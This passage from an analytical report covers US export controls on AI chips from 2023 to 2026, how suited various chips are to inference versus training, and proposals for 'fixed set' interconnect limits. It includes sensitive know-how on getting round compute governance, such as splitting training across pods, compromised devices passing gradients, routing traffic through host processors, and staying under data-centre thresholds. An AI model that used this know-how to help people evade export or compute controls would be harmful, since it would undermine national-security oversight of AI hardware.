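The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The older licence requirements for China stayed in place, and BIS reminded exporters of them a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

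Meanwhile, in April 2025, the government had closed the gap through which Nvidia was selling the H20 by telling the company that the chip needed a licence for China and the other D:5 countries. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP was not part of the test. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but a limit on memory bandwidth restricts decode more directly than any earlier limit on finished chips did.

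The restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences, and in August the Commerce Department began issuing them under an arrangement that gave the government 15% of the revenue. The chip still needed a licence, and the dispute over whether to sell it continued.

### The May 2025 statement on training

These rules did not cover rented chips. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy certain chips could therefore rent them in another country.

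The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on 13 May, was an attempt to limit this with powers the agency already had. These are its "catch-all" controls, which apply to otherwise unrestricted transactions if they would help with certain dangerous uses. The statement lists three activities that may require a licence:

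- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau
- transferring chips that a provider already has to that use
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training

A footnote in the statement defines training as "feeding large quantities of data into the model while using optimization algorithms" to evaluate and improve its output. This definition excludes ordinary inference, which the statement does not mention. The statement therefore covered a provider that trained a model for a Chinese company, but not one that only ran the finished model for the same company.

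The requirement applied to training for a Chinese customer only if the supplier had "knowledge" that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding questions whose answers might oblige them to apply for a licence. A data centre in Malaysia could still rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company to train a commercial chatbot without a licence on these grounds, provided it had no reason to expect a military or weapons use.

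In the statement, BIS went further than the licence requirement. It said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American technology, if they trained models that *could* support such uses for D:5 parties, even if the companies had broken no rule. That condition would cover almost any capable general-purpose model. A cloud provider that depended on Nvidia chips may have worried more about being listed than about the legal duty.

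The underlying catch-all controls require a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, whether the agency plans to train models or run them. The statement itself deals only with training, on the grounds that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses.

### January 2026: more powerful chips, with conditions

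The next rule made it easier to sell chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

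The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. AMD's MI325X is just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000. BIS set no limit on interconnect bandwidth, although applicants have to report it. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same interconnect as the H100, so the rule opened the way to exports of a chip that is good at both training and inference.

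BIS worded its definition of memory bandwidth to prevent the kind of redesign that had caused its earlier problems. The definition covers all memory attached to the chip, whether or not the manufacturer packages them together. Any memory traffic that a designer does not count as interconnect must count toward memory bandwidth. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment to confirm the figures.

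The conditions on use deal mainly with who will use the chips. The exporter has to confirm that they are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no such user will get remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for checking its customers. The exporter also has to give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran. In the preamble, BIS says it expects the receiving site to control cloud services "including AI model training and inference", so here it treats the two alike.

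Two conditions apply to models trained on the chips. A cloud provider or its customer may not transfer the weights to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a customer from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, though many Chinese developers routinely publish their weights. The provider must also keep military and weapons users from remotely accessing any algorithm trained on the chips. This restricts inference, even on other hardware, because those users may not query a model that someone else has lawfully trained.

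The conditions do not stop a civilian company in China from training a frontier model. The main limit on scale is that the total TPP of a given product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers. If those customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could receive 500,000. Running together at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days.

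The easier review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's request for H200s in Shanghai would be considered on its merits, while a request from its subsidiary in Germany for the same chips would still face a presumption of denial.

### November 2026: counting rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, finally required licences for large-scale renting of advanced chips. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", which the rule shortens to SI, so an "SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip that earlier rules called an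 AI chip.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them reach the threshold. The control covers only chips already on the list, so the TPP and density limits from 2023 still largely determine which chips it applies to.

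The control formally applies to the chips rather than the cloud service, so Wiley concludes that it narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The control also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later offers more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

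The most important change from the May 2025 statement is that BIS no longer needs to show what the customer is doing. A supplier does not have to know of any military purpose, and the threshold measures the computing power offered, regardless of how it is used. BIS writes that it wants to keep this power from being used for "training or running of advanced SI models", and it lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. However, the rule's summary mentions only training when it describes what the restrictions will make harder. The older rationale remains, but the licence requirement doesn't depend on it.

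The threshold is low for training. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H200s would need about eight months to train Llama 3 70B and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the same chips could do a lot of inference. Two H200s can hold Llama 3 70B and the caches for about 100 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, so 758 could keep about 40,000 conversations in memory at once. That is plenty for a business with a specialised product but far too little for a popular chatbot. Large Chinese AI services that rent chips abroad will therefore need licensed data centres even if they never train anything there.

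The threshold may still burden training more than inference, because it applies to the combined total of "linked" data centres as well as to single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten separate sites with 700 H200s each might all stay below the threshold. A customer could run independent copies of a model at all ten to serve users in different regions, but a training run across them would require links that lead BIS to count the sites together. The inference service would also have to avoid moving requests automatically between sites, since that balances workloads. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how it adds sites together.

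The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Diversion could undermine every threshold described so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman et al., 2026), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

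The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights. Removing that entry took the 10^26 training threshold out of the chip export rules. The control on data centres adds up TPP, as the Diffusion Rule had done for countries and buyers.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS made one exception based on what the chips are used for. The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because BIS believes they "do not pose the same national security threat". A recommender predicts which products, videos or posts a person will most likely want. Companies train these systems on records of what people have clicked, bought or watched, and then run them each time someone opens a page or an app.

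The exemption covers a whole application, so it does not separate training from inference. A Chinese retailer can use more than 758 H200s in a foreign data centre both to train its recommender and to run it. If the same retailer used that many chips to run a finished language model for customer service, the data centre would need a licence, although the job involves no training. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have large video or shopping businesses outside China as well as their own language models, so the exemption could cover an important part of their computing while the rest comes under the control.

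There is a reasonable case for an exception of this kind. Recommenders use many of the same chips as language models, so a limit on total computing power would otherwise restrict a large and fairly harmless business along with the dangerous uses. But a company could also use its recommendation chips to train a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping. Under the rule, such a switch would require a licence above the threshold, so the data centre's operator has to find out what its customers are running.

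## Can a chip be good at inference and poor at training?

If the chips in a data centre could only do inference, nobody would need to check whether its customers were using them to train models. Nvidia's H20 is the best-known chip that is fast at some kinds of inference but slow at training. Nvidia designed it to stay just below the US export limits of October 2023.

### The H20 and the H100

The two chips are from the same generation and have the same die size, but the H20 is far slower at arithmetic and has slightly more memory.

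| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 148 trillion operations a second | 989 trillion operations a second |
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB a second | 900 GB a second |

The H20's speed and interconnect figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Somala's *Ban the H20* lists the chip's memory. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but that cannot refer to arithmetic speed, because the H20 has 15% of the H100's.

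At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB, so a single H20 or H100 can hold it. During decode for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 GB for every token. This takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9, which limits them to about 57 and 48 tokens a second. IFP, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, also gives the H20 a 20% lead in inference. The difference in memory bandwidth accounts for nearly all of that lead.

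The H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters in this case. Somala writes that chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. At 10%, an H100 performs about 99 trillion operations a second, which the H20 can match.

Training uses much more of that capacity. Pretraining Llama 3 70B takes about 4.4 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. On H20s at the same 40%, it takes about 6.7 times as many, or 29.5 million. With 10,000 chips, the run would last four months on H20s instead of 18 days on H100s.

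The real ratio may be somewhat lower, because the H20's memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic, so its arithmetic units should spend less time waiting for data. IFP's estimates allow for H20s reaching 40% to 90% of peak. H20s at 60% would need about 4.5 times as many chip-hours as H100s at 40%, and H20s at 90% would need about three times as many.

### Why the H20's lead shrinks with more users

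Serving more users at once raises a chip's output only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, and the H20 has little. Both the H20 and the H100 process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, multiplication by the weights reaches the H20's arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous requests and the H100's at about 295.

The table shows the theoretical output of a server with eight chips, a common size, running Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights. The time for each decode step is the time to read the users' key-value caches plus the time to multiply by the weights, ignoring communication between the chips.

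| Conversations at once | Tokens in each | Eight H20s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 9,100 tokens a second | 7,600 tokens a second |
| 256 | 4,096 | 9,900 tokens a second | 16,600 tokens a second |
| 256 | 512 | 15,500 tokens a second | 60,700 tokens a second |
| 32 | 32,768 | 2,500 tokens a second | 2,100 tokens a second |

With 32 conversations, the H20 server still has its full lead of about 20% over the H100 server. Increasing the number to 256, with conversations of the same length, raises the H20 server's output by only 9% but more than doubles the H100 server's. If the conversations are short, the caches take little time to read and the H100 server is almost four times as fast as the H20 server.

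The H20 has the advantage in long conversations, because reading the caches takes most of the time in each step and the server runs out of memory before it can take on many more users. Somala considers this kind of inference especially important because reasoning models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) often work with long texts.

A change in the model's design can reverse the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed a form of attention that, according to Somala, shrinks the cache by more than 90%. If the caches in the table's second row were a tenth of the size, the H20 server would produce about 16,000 tokens a second and the H100 server about 66,000. The H100 server gains far more because it has spare arithmetic capacity.

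### Prefill on an H20

Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip processes a prompt (prefill), even for one user. With Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes at least 0.48 seconds on an H20 and 0.07 seconds on an H100, the same ratio between the two chips as in training.

Whether a user notices the H20's slower prefill depends on the length of the prompt. If the model writes a 500-token answer to the 1,024-token prompt, the H20 finishes in about 9.3 seconds and the H100 in about 10.6, because decode takes most of the time. For a 500-token summary of a 20,000-token document, the H20 needs about 19 seconds and the H100 about 13. These figures leave out attention, which would add more to the H20's time than to the H100's.

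An operator with both kinds of chip can process prompts on H100s and generate answers on H20s. A company that has only H20s is at a disadvantage in services with long prompts and short answers, such as searching legal documents or reviewing code.

### What it costs to train on weaker chips

An H20 can do everything training requires, including the backward pass and the optimizer update. It also has more memory than an H100, which is an advantage in training. The weights, gradients and optimizer data for Llama 3 70B fill the memory of fourteen H100s but fit on twelve H20s.

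Calling a chip "poor at training" therefore means that training on it costs more. IFP estimates that an H20 costs about $12,000 on average. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which cost about $80,000, far more than buyers have generally paid for an H100. The owner also has to house, power and connect nearly seven times as many chips.

A developer with enough money and chips can still do a large training run on chips that are poor at training. IFP reports that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. If one company connected 100,000 of them and ran them at 40% of peak, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months.

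A higher cost can still hold back a developer that cannot buy more chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Such a developer has to divide a fixed number of chips among training, experiments and serving customers, so slower chips reduce how much it can do.

Comparing older chips with newer ones gives less support to the idea of an inference chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the H200 with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by performance per dollar, because buyers can make up for a slower chip by connecting more of them. It estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. For inference, the H200 ranges from nearly equal in cost to five times as expensive, so its greatest disadvantage is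 in inference jobs that benefit from the larger and faster networks available for Blackwell chips.

### Tencent and DeepSeek

The most direct evidence of large-scale training on H20s comes from Tencent, a Chinese internet and games company. In November 2024 it released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model, with some of its training code. Gupta and colleagues found that the documentation listed H20s as the training chips. The code divides the weights, gradients and optimizer data among many chips and sets up direct transfers between eight-chip servers, which suggests that the training took place in a data centre.

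Gupta and colleagues argue that better software has allowed Chinese developers to overcome limits on hardware. Their examples include mixture-of-experts designs, 16-bit arithmetic and the memory-saving method ZeRO. But developers use all of these on H100s too, so the methods make a given model cheaper to train on either chip and do little to close the gap between the two chips.

IFP points out that the published instructions cover only fine-tuning, so Tencent may have done the pretraining on other chips. Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent used A100s in experiments for another model. If Tencent did the whole training run on H20s, the reported 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken about 16 million chip-hours at 40% of peak, or 68 days on 10,000 chips.

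IFP also argues that Tencent probably built what US rules define as a supercomputer. About 2,700 H20s reach the threshold of 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. IFP calculates that a cluster just below that size would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large, whereas DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in less than two. So a larger cluster would have been convenient, but Tencent has not disclosed how long its training took.

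DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known case of training on weakened chips. According to the company's technical report, which IFP cites, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for less than two months, or at most about 3 million chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half as much as Llama 3 70B's.

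These figures imply that DeepSeek got at least 30% of the H800s' peak 16-bit speed, which is within Somala's normal range for training. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so it used a smaller share of the chips' available speed than the percentage suggests.

V3 is good evidence that slow links between chips need not prevent a large training run. It provides little evidence about slow arithmetic, because the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. If DeepSeek had used H20s at the same share of their peak speed, the run would have taken up to 20 million chip-hours, or about a year on 2,048 chips.

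### Google's separate chips for training and inference

The H20 exists because of export rules, but chip companies have also begun to specialise for commercial reasons. In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its latest TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, explains that Google had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier and decided that customers would benefit from separate designs. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the specifications:

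| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 4-bit numbers | 12,600 trillion operations a second | 10,100 trillion operations a second |
| Memory size | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB a second | 8.6 TB a second |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one closely connected group | 9,600 | up to 1,152 |

Google replaced the 8i's four SparseCores, which speed up look-ups in very large tables, with a unit that quickly combines results from different parts of the chip during decode. It also changed the network so that data passes through at most 7 links between any two chips in a group of 1,024, compared with 16 in the layout Google uses for training. The shorter paths suit mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send a token to any other.

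The 8i has 80% of the 8t's arithmetic speed, so it can train models. Vahdat writes that both chips can run various workloads, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises the 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning includes weight updates, so Google is selling its inference chip partly for training. It has also announced an 8i Max with twice the compute of the 8i. If that figure is per chip, Google's fastest inference chip will do more arithmetic per second than its training chip.

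US limits would treat the 8t and the 8i alike. Multiplying their 4-bit speeds by the bit length gives TPPs of at least 50,400 and 40,400, both more than eight times the threshold for a full licence.

### Huawei divides the work differently

*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech on the plans of the Chinese technology company Huawei, describes two chips with the same processor silicon but different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and recommender systems and has cheaper memory, with a bandwidth of at most 1.6 TB a second. The Ascend 950DT is for decode and training and has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB a second. Epoch AI, a research group, also describes the 950PR as a chip for prefill.

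Huawei grouped training with decode because both need fast memory and fast links. Training also depends on arithmetic, but the two chips have nearly the same arithmetic speed, so the 950DT is the better-equipped chip. The 950PR could still train models. It would be slower than the 950DT at steps that move a lot of data, such as the optimizer update, but not at large multiplications.

In Xu's figures, the chip for training and decode and the chip for prefill both do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives each a TPP of 8,000. A limit on TPP would therefore restrict both chips or neither. A limit on memory bandwidth could restrict the chip for training and decode while still allowing sales of the chip for prefill.

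### Nvidia, Groq, Cerebras and Amazon

Nvidia tried a similar approach to prefill with the Rubin CPX, announced in 2025. It replaced high-bandwidth memory with 128 GB of GDDR7, a cheaper memory common in gaming cards, and made arithmetic about 20% faster than in its general-purpose Rubin chip, according to the technical notes *Rubin CPX*. The CPX's arithmetic would have been easily fast enough for training, but its slower memory would have been a handicap. The notes describe the chip as cancelled by spring 2026. ServeTheHome, a technology news site, reports that Nvidia never officially announced a cancellation but had shifted its focus to decode.

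For decode, Nvidia adopted technology from Groq, which designs inference chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that its Groq 3 LPX racks were in full production. Each rack holds 256 chips and works alongside Rubin chips, which process the prompt and share the work of generating tokens. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model with 100,000 tokens of context.

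The Groq chip uses SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself, instead of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia lists its bandwidth at 150 TB a second, nearly 40 times the H20's, but each chip has only 500 MB of SRAM. Llama 3 70B at 8 bits would fill 140 chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs several racks, according to daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*.

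Nvidia sells these racks only for inference, and their chips come closest to being good at inference and poor at training. The weights, gradients and optimizer data for Llama 3 70B would fill the SRAM of about nine racks, or 2,240 chips, but would fit in the memory of fourteen H100s. The activations for a full batch would need about 160 more racks. Each rack also has 12 TB of ordinary memory that could hold some of this data, but using it would lose the speed that is the main reason to buy the chips. Limits on high-bandwidth memory would not affect such a design, and a limit on the bandwidth of memory attached to a chip might not cover memory inside the processor.

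Relying on SRAM does not by itself prevent training. Cerebras, an American company, makes wafer-sized chips that also keep their fast memory on the processor. In 2023 it used them to train a family of language models, which it published that year. It kept the weights in separate memory and sent them to the chip one layer at a time.

According to daily.dev, Amazon is pairing its Trainium 3 with Cerebras's current chip, the WSE-3, in an arrangement similar to Nvidia's. Amazon named Trainium after training but also uses it for inference. Its older inference chip, Inferentia2, has the same type of processor cores and amount of memory as the first Trainium. The two differ mainly in their links to other chips and in the jobs that Amazon's software supports on them.

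### Limits based on a chip's architecture

TPP gives the same score to chips with quite different strengths, so some researchers have looked at rules that consider more of the design. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) began by testing how much a designer could achieve under the limits the US had already set on arithmetic speed, device bandwidth and performance density. They simulated many compliant designs running a large language model. The optimised designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip in prefill and 27% faster in decode.

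The H20 is consistent with this difference. Under a limit on arithmetic speed, a designer can do little to improve prefill but can still improve decode with better memory.

Ning and Wentzlaff then combined the performance measures with limits on architectural features. A regulator wants chips with similar scores to perform similarly, so the two researchers looked at how widely the simulated results varied among such chips. With the combined measures, the spread was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical arithmetic speed alone. The distinction between data-centre and gaming chips currently depends on marketing. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest basing it on architectural features instead, and using those features to define gaming chips that are inherently weak at AI.

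These simulations dealt with inference, so they do not show whether an architectural rule could permit inference and prevent training. The most obvious such rule would set a low limit on a chip's arithmetic speed relative to its memory bandwidth. The H20 can do 37 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it reads, compared with 295 for the H100, but that ratio was not low enough to prevent training.

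A chip with the H20's memory and a tenth of its arithmetic speed would be a much greater obstacle to training, which would take about 67 times as many chip-hours as on H100s. The chip could still generate 57 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits. But it would reach its arithmetic limit with four users and need more than a minute and a half to process a 20,000-token document. An operator could use other chips to process the prompts, as Nvidia does with its Groq racks, but those chips would need the same fast arithmetic that makes a chip useful for training.

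## Can limits on the links between chips permit inference and prevent training?

Any chip that can run a large language model can also train one, though not always efficiently. However, a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while an operator can serve a finished model on small, independent groups of chips. A government could therefore restrict the links between chips instead of the chips themselves. Such a limit would mostly prevent large training runs that use ordinary methods while still permitting inference. Newer training methods need far less communication, though, and a limit tight enough to stop them would also make some models more expensive to serve.

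### What chips send one another

Data parallelism copies the whole model, tensor parallelism splits each table of weights, and pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. For mixture-of-experts models, developers also use expert parallelism, which puts the sub-networks, or experts, on different chips. In almost every layer, a token's activations then have to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

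| Method | What the chips exchange | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | 280 GB in each direction per copy of Llama 3 70B, at every step |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations inside every layer | 4.6 MB per token from each of eight chips (Llama 3 70B, forward pass) |
| Expert parallelism | Activations to and from the experts | Up to 10 MB per token (DeepSeek-V3, forward pass) |
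| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between one group's layers and the next | 16 KB per token (Llama 3 70B, forward pass) |
| Separate copies for separate users | Only the text, to and from users | 17 bits per token (Llama 3 70B) |

Text takes up so little because Llama 3 70B's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to number them all.

Tensor and expert parallelism need such fast links that developers confine them to groups of closely connected chips, in both training and inference. Developers join those groups into a cluster of thousands of chips only for training, using data parallelism.

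Suppose a developer trains Llama 3 70B on 10,000 H100s in 39 groups of 256, each with its own copy of the model. At 40% of peak speed, a step takes about 0.42 seconds, and each group has to send about 670 GB a second to maintain that pace. If 256 H100s serve the model instead, at 16,600 tokens a second for every eight chips, they send about 1.1 MB of answers a second, so training needs roughly 600,000 times as much bandwidth.

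### The fixed set

In 2022, BIS introduced an interconnect threshold based on the speed of a chip's links, but dropped it a year later. A "fixed set" instead limits how many chips can communicate at full speed. Chips in an authorised group, or pod, exchange data as fast as their hardware allows, but the pod has only a slow connection to everything outside it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on this idea in its October 2023 rule. In its example, a pod has up to 256 AI chips and can send or receive no more than 1 GB a second to or from outside the pod, with the limit applying in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to slow training, because gradients have to travel both ways. BIS would exempt such products from the controls on AI chips. It wanted to prevent the training of large models with dangerous capabilities while allowing training "at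 a small or medium scale".

In early 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described the idea under the name "fixed set". Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that limits on networking could ease some of the trade-offs of denying buyers the chips altogether, but might inadvertently affect other work.

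With ordinary data parallelism, the BIS limit would be very effective. Each exchange of gradients would take 280 seconds, and the 39 pods would need 33 years to train Llama 3 70B. The developer could train the model faster on a single pod, in just under two years, compared with 18 days for 10,000 chips without the limit. A single pod would need about 31 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

A fixed set is much less effective against smaller training runs, because everything inside the pod still works at full speed. One pod of 256 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in less than four months. With Nvidia's newer B200s, it would take about 50 days, so regulators would have to keep shrinking the pod as chips improve.

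Pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers between pods, could get round the limit for very large models. At 1 GB a second, a link can carry the activations for about 61,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B a second. One pod can train on about 244,000 tokens a second by itself, so splitting this model between two pods would only slow training down. But the arithmetic per token grows with the number of weights, while the activations grow only with the model's width. For Llama 3.1 405B, the link could carry the activations for about 30,500 tokens a second, and one pod could train on about 42,000. If the developer compressed the activations to 8 bits, the link could carry them for twice as many tokens, and two pods would be faster than one.

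### Building and enforcing the limit

A chip in a fixed set must be able to check which other chips it is connected to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a design based on a root of trust, a protected component that holds secret keys. The hardware would also have to detect altered firmware or extra chips and then disable itself. In a variant called the adjustable cap, chips identify one another with cryptographic IDs, and a regulator can later change how many may connect.

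It is hard to find a good place to enforce the limit. Cluster management software has information about the whole network, but the owner may be able to tamper with it cheaply. Network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the decryption keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, but its faster links to other chips would probably need their own encryption circuits. Chips also break down, so the owner needs a secure way to replace them in the pod.

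The owner may not have to defeat the protection on every chip. Each pod can add up its own gradients first, so a few compromised devices could pass the totals between pods. The owner could also send data through the servers' main processors, although this would be slower than the direct links.

Nobody has built a fixed set with an enforced limit. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that commercial chips already have much of the necessary security technology. It estimates that manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to harden that technology against well-funded owners who can physically open the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use, and rates networking limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four levels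 of readiness. BIS has not included the exemption in its later chip rules.

Scher and Thiergart propose a version that works with existing chips and that they think could be ready in less than a year. Special networking equipment would give each pod of 128 chips either a normal connection of 400 gigabits a second or a slow one of 1 megabit a second. They chose 128 because Meta used that many H100s for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pretraining. They aim to make large training runs perhaps 100 times slower. Inspectors and security cameras would check the equipment without needing access to anyone's code or model weights.

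Operators would sometimes need the fast connection, because loading the weights of Llama 3 70B at 1 megabit a second would take 13 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing it briefly, for instance once every 48 hours. Gradients could leave the pod while the fast connection is open, so inspectors would have to control what passes through. They would also have to look for hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think a pod could join a distributed training run at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A country that left the treaty could remove the limit by changing the equipment.

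A limit of one megabit a second is 8,000 times lower than the BIS limit, and may be too low even for text. A pod of 128 H100s serving Llama 3 70B to many users would generate about 4.5 megabits of text a second, which a limit of 10 megabits a second would allow. Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and accept that such a limit might rule out serving models that produce images or video.

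### Models that run on hundreds of chips

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fits on eleven H100s, so a pod of 128 can easily hold it. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to accommodate. DeepSeek-V3 would barely fit on nine H100s at 8 bits per weight, but DeepSeek's technical report describes groups of at least 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode. In 2025 the company described a later version of its service that used decode groups of 144 chips.

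DeepSeek uses these large groups to serve more users at once. V3 has 256 specialised experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them, so on average an expert receives one token in 32. Each expert needs about 295 tokens at a time to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, so the operator has to process about 9,400 requests together. Nine chips don't have enough memory for that many key-value caches. When the operator spreads the model over hundreds of chips, each chip holds only a few experts per layer and has memory left for caches.

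A pod of 128 chips would be too small for either of DeepSeek's decode arrangements, and a pod of 256 would be too small for the original one. Splitting a decode group between two pods would not work, because a 1 GB/s link could carry the expert traffic for only about 100 tokens a second. DeepSeek could still serve the model from smaller groups, but each chip would handle fewer users, so every answer would cost more.

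Operators would also have to keep prefill and decode in the same pod. The cache for a 20,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B is about 6.6 GB, which would take nearly seven seconds to send over a link of 1 GB per second and more than 14 hours at 1 megabit per second.

Inference hardware is moving towards larger groups of linked chips. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) argues that today's groups of about 72 to 144 GPUs already limit inference. Electrical links must leave a chip along its edge, where they compete for space with the connections to memory. The paper proposes optical links that could join more than 1,152 GPUs. Google already offers its TPU 8i in groups of up to 1,152 chips.

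If BIS raised its limit to allow groups of that size, it would also allow much more training. A single pod of 1,152 H100s could train Llama 3 70B in a little over five months. Counting chips is also a poor way to set the limit. A model with a trillion parameters needs several of Nvidia's 256-chip Groq racks, so a limit of 256 would most restrict the chips least suited to training. A limit on a pod's total TPP would avoid this problem.

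### Training with less communication

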